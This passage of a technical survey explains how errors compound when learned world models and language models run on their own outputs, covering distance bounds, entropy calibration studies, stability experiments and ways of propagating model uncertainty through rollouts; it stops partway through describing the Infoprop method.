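The log-loss limit and the overlap argument start from different quantities, so the square root in the log-loss limit does not by itself mean that error grows more slowly. Two errors with the same excess log loss of 0.001 nats per step illustrate the difference. One is in the two-state example, where the model assigns a 0.1% chance of leaving a state that is in fact permanent. The other is in a model of a fair coin that assigns heads a probability of 52.2% on every toss.

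| Distance between real and modeled distributions | T = 1 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented 0.1% risk | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| Coin at 52.2% instead of 50% | 0.022 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Log-loss limit, √(Tε/2) | 0.022 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The invented risk starts with a much smaller distance than the coin but has a larger one by step 1,000. In 1,000 tosses, the model's expected number of heads is 22 higher than the real coin's, but random variation partly hides this error because the number of heads has a standard deviation of about 16. Random variation does not hide the invented risk, because the real system never leaves the permanent state, so a single departure reveals the error.

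Kontorovich makes the same comparison with equal one-step distances. Suppose n steps are independent and each has a one-step distance of 1/n. The joint distance exceeds 0.63 if the model assigns probability 1/n to an event that never happens, but is at most 1/√n, or 0.032 for 1,000 steps, if the error is in the probability of a nearly fair coin. One-step distances alone therefore don't determine the joint distance, even roughly.

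Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that is correct up to a constant factor for independent steps. For a yes-or-no event that has one fixed probability in reality and another in the model, the distance grows in proportion to the horizon while the event is unlikely to occur even once. Once several occurrences are likely, it grows with the square root. Failures that engineers hope never to see fall in the first regime. (How such errors affect particular safety properties is the subject of a later section.)

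Avital and colleagues also recall that, given a sample equally likely to come from either distribution, the best possible guesser identifies its source with probability ½(1 + TV). At a distance of 0.63, that probability is 82%. A guesser with a long enough trajectory could detect almost any recurring error, so the distance between trajectory distributions usually approaches 1 as the horizon grows. Such a model may still be useful, because the events that distinguish it from the real system may be irrelevant to its intended use.

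### Models that cannot represent the truth

Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether training on log loss makes errors grow with the horizon. The question matters most for a model that cannot represent the true process, such as the warning-light model that used only the latest reading.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses among candidate models by their log loss on recorded sequences. It measures the chosen model's error by the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole sequences and the true one. Like total variation, this distance limits the error in the probability of any event. If the true process is among the candidates, the squared distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training sequences, regardless of the horizon T. If it is not,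 the chosen model can be far worse than the best candidate. In one example, the best candidate has a squared distance of at most ε², but the learner chooses a model whose squared distance is of order ε²T. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no training objective that adds up separate losses for each step can avoid a factor of order T.

Xu and colleagues call this growth an artifact of the Hellinger distance. They measure error by joint KL divergence, the quantity that log loss minimizes, and find that the chosen model's error stays within a constant factor of the best candidate's at every horizon. Limited data adds a further error that grows in proportion to the horizon, but collecting more sequences can reduce it.

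Both results can be true because the candidate with the lowest KL divergence need not have the lowest Hellinger distance. A candidate that matches the real system almost perfectly but gives far too little probability to one occasional event has a small Hellinger distance and a large KL divergence, so selecting by log loss may rule it out. The horizon-free guarantee is also only relative to the best candidate. If that candidate has a fixed excess loss at each step, its joint divergence grows in proportion to T, so even the best candidate may not give accurate probabilities over 1,000 steps.

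### Distance in state space

Total variation distance and KL divergence don't depend on how far apart two states are. If a model places a cup one millimetre from its true position, with no randomness in either position, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had put the cup in another room. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, which is one millimetre in the cup example.

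The result then depends on how sensitive the dynamics are. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states, known as the Lipschitz constant. If the model is off by d after some number of steps, the next step can stretch this error to at most Ld and add a new error of at most ε. Repeating the argument over T steps gives a limit of

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{T−1}) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

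or simply Tε when L = 1. Asadi and colleagues prove this for stochastic models with a fixed sequence of actions. The one-step Wasserstein distance must be at most ε in every state and for every action, and L can be the constant of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, small changes in L make a large difference.

| L | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
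| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 |

When L is below 1, the dynamics are a contraction. Old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 in the first row. When L is above 1, the dynamics can be expansive, and early errors may grow exponentially. Papers that introduce new kinds of world model often cite this case. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026), for example, uses it to argue against running a model one step at a time.

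L describes the worst case, so error in a typical rollout may grow much more slowly. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives a similar limit for models whose state is a network of connected nodes, and estimates the growth factor for seven kinds of network. For fully connected networks the estimate was 225, which would allow very large errors within a few steps. Yet the error in those rollouts hardly changed between steps 4 and 32, and none of the three runs diverged. All three runs on networks with a few highly connected hubs did diverge, although the estimated factor there was only 24.

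A policy that reacts to the state can also change the factor. Suppose a disturbance grows by 10% per step when the actions are fixed in advance. If a controller observes the disturbance and, at each step, removes 30% of the size it had at the start of that step, the factor falls from 1.1 to 0.8, and the combined system is a contraction. A badly tuned controller can raise the factor instead.

A model that is a contraction can still give inaccurate probabilities. The tank is a contraction in reality (L = 0.99) and in the model (L = 0.95). In the long run, the Wasserstein distance between the real and modeled temperature distributions is only 3.0 degrees, but the model's estimate of how often the tank goes outside its 15-degree limit is wrong by orders of magnitude. The theorem of Asadi and colleagues applies to this pair only if the range of temperatures is restricted, because the one-step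 error of 0.04x otherwise has no upper limit.

The Wasserstein distance limits the error in the average of any quantity that changes gradually with the state, such as a reward that falls off with distance from a target. This limit does not apply to the probability of a collision, because an indicator of contact jumps from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily small distance, so a one-millimetre error may decide whether a gripper touches a glass.

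### The same error on three scales

These limits can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a real system follows x′ = 1.1x + e, where e is normal noise with variance 1, and the model adds an extra 0.01 at every step. Both start at x = 0 and run for 50 steps.

| Measure of the error | At each step | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance between states | 0.01 | 11.6 |
| Total variation distance, by the overlap argument | 0.004 | at most 0.18 |
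| Total variation distance, from log loss | 0.00005 nats | at most 0.035 |

The state error has grown more than a thousandfold and exactly equals the Lipschitz limit. Yet the modeled probability of any event within those 50 steps is within 3.5 percentage points of the real one. The exact distance between the trajectory distributions is 0.028. The expansion that magnifies the model's error also magnifies the noise. By step 50, the real system's state has a standard deviation of 256, so a shift of 11.6 barely changes the probability of any event.

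If the noise standard deviation were 0.001 instead of 1, the Wasserstein distance after 50 steps would still be 11.6. But a shift of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations, so the real and modeled distributions would barely overlap after a single step. The probability limits would rightly be useless from the start, because by step 50 the real states would be spread over a fraction of a unit and the modeled ones would lie more than 11 units away.

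## What measurements show when models run on their own outputs

The mathematical limits describe how large a rollout's error could become. Researchers measure the actual error by letting trained models run on their own outputs and comparing the results with real data. Language models are a good place to start because they are the largest stochastic sequence models developers train one step at a time.

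A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats. In world-model terms, the text so far is the state and a generated passage is a rollout.

### Entropy calibration

A model's log loss on real text is an average over tokens people wrote. Averaging the same quantity over tokens the model generated gives the entropy of its generations. A model is entropy calibrated if the two averages are equal. Braverman and colleagues introduced this test in 2019, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) applied it to much larger models.

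If Q equals P, generated and real text have the same distribution, so the averages must agree. A gap between them therefore proves that the trajectory distributions differ, and its direction can also indicate how they differ. In samples from one model, Cao and colleagues found that passages with very high entropy were incoherent, while those with very low entropy were repetitive or copied the training data word for word.

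The absence of a gap proves much less, because entropy calibration compares two overall averages, and errors can cancel in them just as they can in a PIT histogram. The machine model described earlier, which gives "degraded" a probability of 10% at every step, has an entropy of 0.325 nats per step. Its log loss on the real machine is also 0.325 nats, because the real machine is degraded on 10% of steps. The model is therefore perfectly entropy calibrated, yet its probability of a 20-step run without a breakdown is wrong by 62 percentage points. The tank model is also entropy calibrated, with entropy and log loss both at 1.458 nats.

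### The first measurements

Braverman and colleagues tested four language models, including GPT-2. They started each model from a random point in real text, generated more than 500 continuations, and measured the average entropy at the 700th token. They reported the results as perplexity, the exponential of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

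| Model | Training text | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity of its own text at token 700 | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| LSTM with convolutional inputs | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on real text and the largest rise when run on its own outputs, although models trained on different texts can only be compared loosely. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's validation data, so Braverman and colleagues used several *New York Times* articles instead.

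They also describe an extreme case that shows how a tiny one-step error could have such an effect. A model generates text correctly but has a small probability at each step of switching permanently to tokens chosen uniformly at random. Suppose that probability is 0.001, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and real text has an entropy of 3 nats per token. On real text, the model's log loss rises by only about 0.001 nats per token, because it assigns just 0.1% of its probability to switching. But after 1,000 tokens, 63% of its generations have switched. Random tokens have an entropy of 10.8 nats, so the average entropy per token across generations rises from 3 nats to 7.9.

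### Does scale help?

GPT-2 is small by current standards, and a much larger model might not have this problem. Cao and colleagues tested this on 19 models from four families: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). These were base models, trained only to predict text and not yet tuned to follow instructions.

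The models completed Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues took 5,000 examples, gave the model 128 tokens of the human-written text (plus any story prompt or problem statement), and let it generate up to 1,024 more. They then subtracted the log loss on the human continuation from the entropy of the generated one.

On human text, log loss stayed flat or fell slightly from the start of a passage to the end. On generated text, entropy rose with each step. Later tokens are therefore not inherently harder to predict, and the rise comes from running the models on their own output. (The unquantized models generated the text, but copies compressed to 4 bits supplied the probabilities. This could add a little to the measured entropy, though it gives no obvious reason for entropy to keep rising.)

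To measure the effect of scale, Cao and colleagues fitted a power law, in which calibration error is proportional to model size raised to some exponent. An exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference. Across all the families, the exponent was around −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. The newer families did somewhat better than the older ones:

| | Exponent, text | Error left in a model 100 times larger | Exponent, code | Error left in a model 100 times larger |
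|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Llama 2 | about 0 | 100% | about −0.2 | 40% |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | 55% | about −0.35 | 20% |

Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer families benefit from late training on cleaner, less varied data. They can't confirm this, because only Pythia's developers have published full training details. Even the better exponent for text implies only a small improvement from a hundredfold increase in size. The newest of these models date from 2024, so the trend may have changed since.

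### Rare tokens

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a toy model that resembles the random-switching example. The model counts the tokens in its training data and generates new ones with the same frequencies. If it generates a token that appeared only once in training, it "derails" and produces high-entropy output from then on. The chance of derailing at each step is therefore the share of the training data made up of such tokens.

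How fast does this share fall as the training data grows? In many kinds of text, the frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, the ones that occur about once have a frequency near 1/m, which puts them at a rank of about m^(1/α). The number of such tokens grows at the same rate, so their share of the data changes as

m^(1/α − 1).

For code, Cao and colleagues measured α = 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, so ten times as much data cuts the chance of derailing by about half. For stories, α = 1.114 and the exponent is −0.10, so ten times as much data cuts that chance by only a fifth, and a tenfold reduction would take 10 billion times as much data. As a training set grows, new rare tokens appear in it almost as fast as the old ones stop being rare.

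The toy model also predicts that the error grows with each step of a passage. If the chance of derailing is r per step and derailing adds C nats, the average entropy at step t is about rtC higher while rt is small. The total excess over a passage of L tokens is then about rCL²/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

These predictions are close to the measured exponents, but the agreement is weak evidence for the mechanism. There are only three datasets, and the two text datasets have nearly the same measured exponent, so the comparison rests largely on the difference between text and code. For Wikipedia, α is 0.918, and the formula predicts that error gets slightly worse with scale. Strictly, the formula doesn't apply there, because with an unlimited vocabulary the frequencies have a finite sum only if α is above 1. The toy model also describes the effect of the amount of training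 data, whereas the experiment varied the number of parameters, and the two match only if developers increase both in proportion. Comparing exponents cannot show whether incoherent passages begin with a rare token. An experimenter could test that directly by inserting rare tokens into generated text and measuring the entropy that follows.

### Suppressing the drift

Current language models produce long, coherent text partly because developers change the distribution the models sample from, often by lowering the temperature. Sampling at temperature τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens.

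Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Each reduction lowered the entropy of the generations but raised the log loss on human text. The temperature that closed the gap was similar for models of different sizes. The generations became more stable because the models gave less probability to some of the things people write.

This would be a bad tradeoff for a world model. If the next state has a 1% probability of being a failure, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 lowers that probability to 0.3%. The rollouts would look cleaner, but anyone counting failures in them would find about a third as many at each step.

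Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant, also lowered entropy and raised log loss. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect was stronger in larger models, and after tuning the largest ones had lower entropy than log loss. The evidence across families is mixed, because tuning appeared to increase the calibration error in Llama 3. Cao and colleagues suspect that a problem with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, caused this increase.

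In theory, the gap can be closed without raising the log loss. Braverman and colleagues proved that applying a single temperature to the probabilities of whole passages would close it, but this requires summing probabilities over every possible passage. Cao and colleagues proved that lowering the probability of tokens that lead to high-entropy continuations can achieve a similar result one token at a time, assuming another model can predict this future entropy accurately. They call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

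### Stable and unstable machines

In language, we have no equation for the true process, so we can't say whether a small error will grow or shrink. In simulated systems, researchers can control this. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, built a linear system with three state variables and set all its eigenvalues to a chosen number, ρ. If the magnitude of ρ is below 1, the system is stable and disturbances eventually die away; if it is above 1, they grow. Lambert and colleagues trained neural networks on 100 trajectories to predict one step ahead, ran them on their own predictions, and measured the squared error at each step on 100 other trajectories.

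When the system was clearly stable, the error did not compound at all, and it soon reached a steady level. As ρ approached 1, the error grew quickly, and beyond 1 it grew too fast to plot. Other factors mattered less:

- More random noise raised the error at every horizon but did not make it grow faster.
- Going from 3 state variables to 81 had little effect on growth, as long as the researchers limited how strongly the variables acted on one another. Without that limit, error grew rapidly.
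- The type of neural network sometimes made a large difference on simulated robots, but no type was consistently the best.

The stable cases also show how loose the Lipschitz limit can be. Even when ρ is 0.5, one step of this system can multiply the difference between two states by up to about 1.9, because the variables also affect one another. The limit therefore allows exponential growth, but the measured error levelled off because the long-run effect of a disturbance depends on the eigenvalues rather than on the largest increase possible in one step.

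Lambert and colleagues also used recordings from real robots, including flights of one to five seconds by a 27-gram quadrotor. Predictions were clearly more accurate when the model took longer time steps, even though the same number of steps then covered more time.

### When errors level off

Lambert and colleagues report that prediction error in long rollouts usually levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. They also report that, on the linear system, always predicting zero did about as well as the neural networks.

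The tank from the earlier example shows why. The real temperature follows x′ = 0.99x plus noise, and the faulty model uses 0.95 in place of 0.99. Suppose we score only the model's mean prediction, as Lambert and colleagues did. The mean squared errors are:

| Steps ahead | Perfect model | Faulty model | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 50.3 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 50.3 |
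| 100 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

All three end at 50.3, the variance of the temperature. Even a perfect model can't predict future noise, so its error has to rise to this level. The faulty model reaches the same level, although it badly underestimates the time spent outside the 15-degree limit.

A plateau in squared error is therefore encouraging only if it lies well below the error of a constant guess. Lambert and colleagues suggest such cases might exist but do not identify one. A more useful check for a stochastic model is whether the spread of its rollouts levels off at the spread of the real system, and the faulty tank model fails this check.

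### Keeping rollouts bounded

Errors can also level off because the network's design prevents them from growing. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. They found that layer normalization, a common network component, made it much easier to train policies on rollouts hundreds of steps long.

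The model predicts the change from one state to the next by computing k intermediate numbers, called features, and multiplying them by a weight matrix, W. Without normalization, an unusual state can produce very large features and so a large predicted change, which leads to an even more unusual state, and the cycle continues. Layer normalization rescales the feature vector to length √k, so the average predicted change in one step cannot exceed √k‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After H steps, the predicted state is at most H√k‖W‖ from where it started, a bound that grows linearly with H.

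Ni and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. They ran 200 rollouts with each version of the model, stopping only when the numbers became too large for the computer to store. Without normalization, the predicted states began to grow rapidly after about 10 steps. With normalization, the states stayed bounded, their error grew much less, and the predicted rewards were more stable.

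Normalization limits how far a rollout can travel but does not make it accurate. A model that predicted no movement at all would satisfy the same limit. The faulty tank model also stays bounded, and its errors are dangerous because its rollouts look steady.

Bounded rollouts were very useful for training policies. Ni and colleagues stopped each rollout when the model's uncertainty became too high, and on most tasks a quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. A stricter stopping rule, which shortened the rollouts, lowered the average score on 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

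Longer rollouts helped because they reduced the weight of an estimate that tends to be too high. The algorithm values an action by adding up the predicted rewards along the rollout, then adding this estimate of the rewards that come after the rollout ends, discounted by how far away they are. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps and only 5% after 300.

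These scores measure how well the resulting policies performed in the true environment, but not whether the model gave the right probabilities to events along the way. Ni and colleagues also used the true environment to tune two settings for each dataset. On a set of maze tasks, the method scored 28.8 on average, while the best earlier model-based method scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues attribute the low score to frequent contact between the robot and its surroundings, recordings that covered few situations, and rewards too rare to guide learning.

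### Which error is compounding?

"Compounding error" describes how an error grows but doesn't identify its source. For example, a model may have learned what motion usually looks like (kinematics) without learning how forces produce it (dynamics). Its rollouts would be smooth and plausible but would fail when the forces changed.

Suppose a model learns from videos of a puck sliding across a floor, with friction slowing it by 1 metre per second every second. Someone then polishes the floor, and the puck slows by only half as much. The model still applies the old rate, even though the first few frames show the puck slowing less. If the puck starts at 5 metres per second, the model's predicted position is wrong by 0.25 metres after one second and by 4 metres after four.

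The model would predict the wrong change in speed even if every input were real. Compounding adds to the error, since each step starts from a speed that is already wrong, and a plot of the error would look like ordinary compounding. Neither keeping the rollout bounded nor training the model to recover from its own mistakes on the old floor would correct the predicted change in speed.

A model can learn a robot's gait without learning the physics that makes it possible. A one-step test on recordings from the original floor would not reveal this fault. To look for it, an engineer can change a physical condition, such as friction, and check whether the rollouts change as the real system does. Tests are most informative near a threshold, such as the friction below which a walking robot slips and falls. If the real robot falls and the simulated one keeps walking, the model has not learned how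 the gait depends on friction.

### Where chaotic rollouts settle

In a chaotic system, tiny differences between trajectories grow until the trajectories are unrelated, so no model can follow a particular one for long. It is more reasonable to expect rollouts to have the right long-run statistics, such as the share of time spent in each region of state space. Even a model with a very small one-step error can get these statistics wrong.

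The tent map sends a number x between 0 and 1 to 2x if x is at most 0.5, and to 2(1 − x) otherwise. Almost every starting point gives a chaotic trajectory that spends equal time in intervals of equal length. One exception is 2/3, which maps to itself. A model that is exact except within 0.001 of 2/3, where it always returns 2/3, has a maximum one-step error of 0.002 and a root-mean-square error of about 0.00005.

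In this model, a rollout that comes within 0.001 of 2/3 never moves again. A rollout outside that range can enter it only by first landing within 0.0005 of 1/3, which has a probability of about 0.1% at each step. After 1,000 steps, about 63% of rollouts have stopped moving.

Each of these rollouts stays within 0.002 of a possible real trajectory, which mathematicians call shadowing. The real trajectory starts from a slightly different point and lands on exactly 2/3. The probability of choosing such a starting point at random is zero, but trajectories like this are usual in the model.

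The trap shows most clearly in the model's slope, which is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Near 2/3, the real slope is −2 and the model's is 0. The root-mean-square error in the slope is 0.09, more than 1,000 times the error in the output, so training a model to match slopes as well as outputs would penalize this fault far more heavily. If training keeps every slope greater than 1 in absolute value, nearby trajectories always separate and no such trap can exist. The technique is called Jacobian matching, after the matrix that the slopes form when there are several state variables.

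Jacobian matching can still fail if the real system has places where the slope is close to zero. The logistic map, x′ = 4x(1 − x), is also chaotic, but its slope is zero at x = 0.5. Suppose a model uses 3.96027 instead of 4. Its outputs are off by at most 0.01 and its slopes by at most 0.04. Yet almost all its rollouts eventually repeat the same four values, roughly 0.5, 0.99, 0.04 and 0.15. This cycle passes almost exactly through the flat point at 0.5, which pulls nearby trajectories together. The real system spends 23% of its time between 0.6 and 0.9, but the model's rollouts never enter that range once they settle into the cycle.

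Slopes are also hard to obtain in practice. Recordings show where a system went but not where it would have gone from a slightly different state, so slopes usually have to come from known equations or a simulator. A system with 1,000 state variables has a million slopes at every point. Even a model with a small average slope error can still have a trap if the trap is narrow enough.

Random noise helps keep rollouts from staying trapped. If the model with the trap at 2/3 added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each step, a trapped rollout would escape on the next step more than nine times out of ten. The risk of trapping is greatest for systems that are nearly deterministic and for models whose noise is too small.

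## Uncertainty about the model itself over many steps

Each faulty model so far has used one fixed set of next-step probabilities. But several versions of the dynamics may fit the training data about equally well, and many world models represent this uncertainty. How a rollout uses it can change the predicted risk by a factor of a hundred, even when the one-step forecasts are identical.

A forecast may be uncertain because the process is random, as when gusts of wind push a drone around. Each step adds new uncertainty of this kind, which is called aleatoric. A forecast may also be uncertain because the engineer doesn't know which model is true, for example when the drone's mass is unknown. The source of this epistemic uncertainty stays fixed along a trajectory, since the drone's mass is the same throughout the flight. A one-step forecast combines both kinds of uncertainty into a single spread.

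### One draw per trajectory or one per step

Suppose a system follows

x′ = x + θ + e,

where e is fresh normal noise with standard deviation 1 and θ is a constant drift. The engineer doesn't know θ, but the data suggest a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. From any recorded state x, the forecast for the next state is normal with mean x and variance 1 + 0.09 = 1.09.

A simulator can draw θ once and keep it for the whole trajectory, or draw a new θ at every step. Both procedures give the same one-step forecast from a recorded state, so scoring those forecasts cannot distinguish the two. Starting from x = 0, the variance after T steps is 0.09T² + T with one draw per trajectory and 0.09T + T with a new draw per step.

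| Steps | Variance, one θ per trajectory | Variance, new θ at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 19 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 91,000 | 1,090 |

After 100 steps, the chance that x is above 30 is 17% with one draw and 0.2% with fresh draws.

Errors shared across steps add up faster than independent errors, which partly cancel. A drift of 0.3 that lasts for 100 steps moves the system by 30, while a hundred independent drifts of typical size 0.3 add up to only about 3. Uncertainty about θ makes up just 8% of the one-step variance. But with one draw of θ per trajectory, it contributes as much variance as the noise after 11 steps and 90% of the total after 100.

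The right procedure depends on how long the unknown quantity really stays the same. If θ stands for the drone's mass, the simulator should draw it once. If it stands for gusts that change at every step, fresh draws are correct, and θ is simply more noise. There are cases in between: a wind that changes every 20 steps would give a variance of 280 after 100 steps. (Verification methods that allow a set of transition probabilities face a similar choice, which a later section covers.)

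The 17% is an average over all the values of θ that the engineer cannot rule out, so even unlimited testing on the real system may not reproduce it. If θ is really 0, x ends above 30 in 0.1% of runs, and if θ is 0.3, it does so in half of them. More data will change the 17%, because watching the real system for 100 steps would cut the standard deviation of θ from 0.3 to about 0.095. The variance for the next 100 steps would then fall from 1,000 to 190, of which 100 still comes from the noise.

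When a rollout uses a single θ throughout, its earlier steps also help predict its later ones. If a rollout has risen by 8 in its first ten steps, its θ is probably positive, and the best forecast for the next step is a further rise of 0.38. A model that uses only the current state would forecast no change on average. θ is in effect a hidden state, like the machine's condition in the warning-light example, except that it never changes.

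### Gaussian processes

In most systems, the unknown is a whole function rather than one number. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. If f(x) is the average next state after x, the process gives f(x) a normal distribution at every x, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at different states are correlated. With the most common kernel, the correlation between f(x) and f(x′) is

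exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length scale. For two states one unit apart, the correlation is 0.995 if ℓ is 10 and practically zero if ℓ is 0.1.

The length scale therefore determines how long an error lasts. If ℓ is 10 and f is higher than expected at the current state, it will also be higher than expected at the states the rollout visits next. Many established methods instead take the mean and variance of f at the current state and treat its value there as independent of its values at all earlier states.

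Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, call this the independence assumption. They simulated 20,000 trajectories of x′ = 0.95x + θ + e, with θ either constant or redrawn at every step, to represent processes with long and short length scales. The trajectories spread much more when θ was constant. Methods that assume independence predict the smaller spread for both systems, because the two processes look the same at any single state.

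This system pulls x back towards zero, so with a constant θ, x settles around 20θ instead of moving away forever. In the long run, a constant θ still contributes 39 times as much variance as a redrawn one.

The gap can be wider if the pull itself is uncertain, the second case that Hewing and colleagues simulated. Suppose the multiplier has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05. About 16% of draws are then above 1, and a rollout that keeps such a draw will grow without limit. If the simulator instead redraws the multiplier at every step, high values don't last, and the variance settles at about 10.5. An engineer checking those rollouts for runaway behaviour would wrongly conclude that it doesn't happen.

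Hewing and colleagues describe three ways to keep the correlations:

- **Condition on the rollout.** The simulator treats each simulated transition as a new observation and updates the Gaussian process before drawing the next state. This is exact, but its cost grows with the cube of the horizon, so a 1,000-step rollout costs about a million times as much as a 10-step one.
- **Draw an approximate function.** The simulator writes f as a weighted sum of fixed functions and draws the weights once per trajectory. The cost grows only in proportion to the horizon. Ten functions were enough to match the exact method closely in these examples, though complex systems may need hundreds or thousands.
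- **Approximate without sampling.** A formula gives a joint normal distribution for the whole trajectory, using the correlations between points on the average path. It was almost perfect for the unknown offset but made large errors for the unknown multiplier. As the average path approaches zero, an uncertain multiplier has almost nothing to multiply, so the formula misses the uncertainty on trajectories far from that path.

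### Why smaller time steps make it worse

Under the independence assumption, shortening the time step makes the estimated uncertainty less accurate, even though engineers usually shorten it to make a simulation more accurate. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) shows this with a noise-free system. The state x changes at the rate −ax + B, where a is known and B is an unknown constant with variance β. Every trajectory settles at B/a, so the true long-run variance is β/a².

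If the simulator moves forward in steps of length h and treats the state and the model as independent each time, the variance settles instead at

(β/a²) × ah/(2 − ah).

With a = 1, this is 5% of the true value when h = 0.1 and 0.5% when h = 0.01. Shorter steps mean more independent draws per second of simulated time, so more of the uncertainty cancels. Solving the equation exactly within each step barely changes the result, which rules out numerical error as the cause.

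Ridderbusch and colleagues trace the fault to a missing covariance in a formula that Girard and colleagues published in 2003. The starting state may be independent of B, but every later state depends on B, because B helped to produce it. When Ridderbusch and colleagues included the covariance, the variance matched the exact solution. They think earlier work on multi-step prediction has probably underestimated uncertainty, but say that finding out how widespread the problem is would take further study.

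The practice remains common. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, review controllers that plan over a limited horizon, carry out the first action and plan again. Most such controllers chain one-step predictions, because a single model then serves every horizon and is easier to train. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that neglecting the correlations can make the uncertainty estimates much worse, depending on what is uncertain.

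Frequent replanning limits the error. In the drift example, a controller that looks ten steps ahead would use a standard deviation of 3.3 instead of the correct 4.4. Using the same shortcut to assess a 1,000-step run would give 33 instead of 302.

### Uncertainty about which equation holds

The form of the law governing the dynamics may also be uncertain. *SJEPA* (Huang, 2026) proposes a world model that learns a compact summary of its observations and a short equation for how that summary changes. The Bayesian version uses the data to assign probabilities to candidate equations, their coefficients and the size of the noise. A Gaussian process can be added to capture regular behaviour that the equation misses. The forecast for the next state averages over all of these.

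Averaging over the possible laws again at every step would mix them. Suppose the data make it equally likely that a pendulum has no friction or that air resistance slows it down. If each rollout keeps one law, half of the simulated pendulums keep swinging as before and half slow down. If the simulator redraws the law at every step, they all slow down at roughly half the rate that air resistance would cause, which neither law predicts.

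A coherent rollout would therefore draw the equation, its coefficients, the noise level and the correction function once, and redraw only the noise at each step. How well this would work is unknown. Huang's experiments cover only the version with a single fitted equation, on simulated pendulums, and he lists the calibration of the Bayesian version as untested.

### Ensembles of neural networks

A common approach with neural networks is to train an ensemble of them on the same problem from different random initializations. Each network predicts a mean and a noise variance for the next state. The average of their noise variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of their means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

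*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) described two ways to run such an ensemble forward, both called trajectory sampling. A rollout can use a member picked at random at every step, or the same member throughout.

Suppose five ensemble members have learned drifts of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for the system above. If each rollout uses the same member throughout, the chance of being above 30 after 100 steps is 20%. This is the average of 84% under the member with drift 0.4, 16% under the member with drift 0.2, and close to zero under the other three, so it would be worth collecting data to find out which member is right. Picking a new member at every step gives 0.2% and hides how much the chance depends on the member.

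Picking a new member at every step nevertheless became the usual choice in model-based reinforcement learning, according to *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025). The paper finds that these rollouts spread too widely, which seems to be the opposite of Hewing and colleagues' complaint.

The two papers compare the rollouts with different references. In the drift example, fresh draws give a variance of 109 after 100 steps. The real system's variance is 100, whatever its θ, while the variance that reflects everything the engineer doesn't know is far higher, at 1,000. An engineer assessing risk needs the 1,000. Training a policy requires simulated experience that resembles real experience, so for that purpose any variance above 100 is a distortion.

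### Infoprop

Frauenknecht and colleagues designed a rollout method called Infoprop to remove this distortion. Each step works as follows:

1. Every member of the ensemble forecasts a mean and a noise variance.
2. Infoprop combines these into a single forecast, with more weight on members that predict less noise. The scatter of the members' means around the combined mean gives the epistemic variance.
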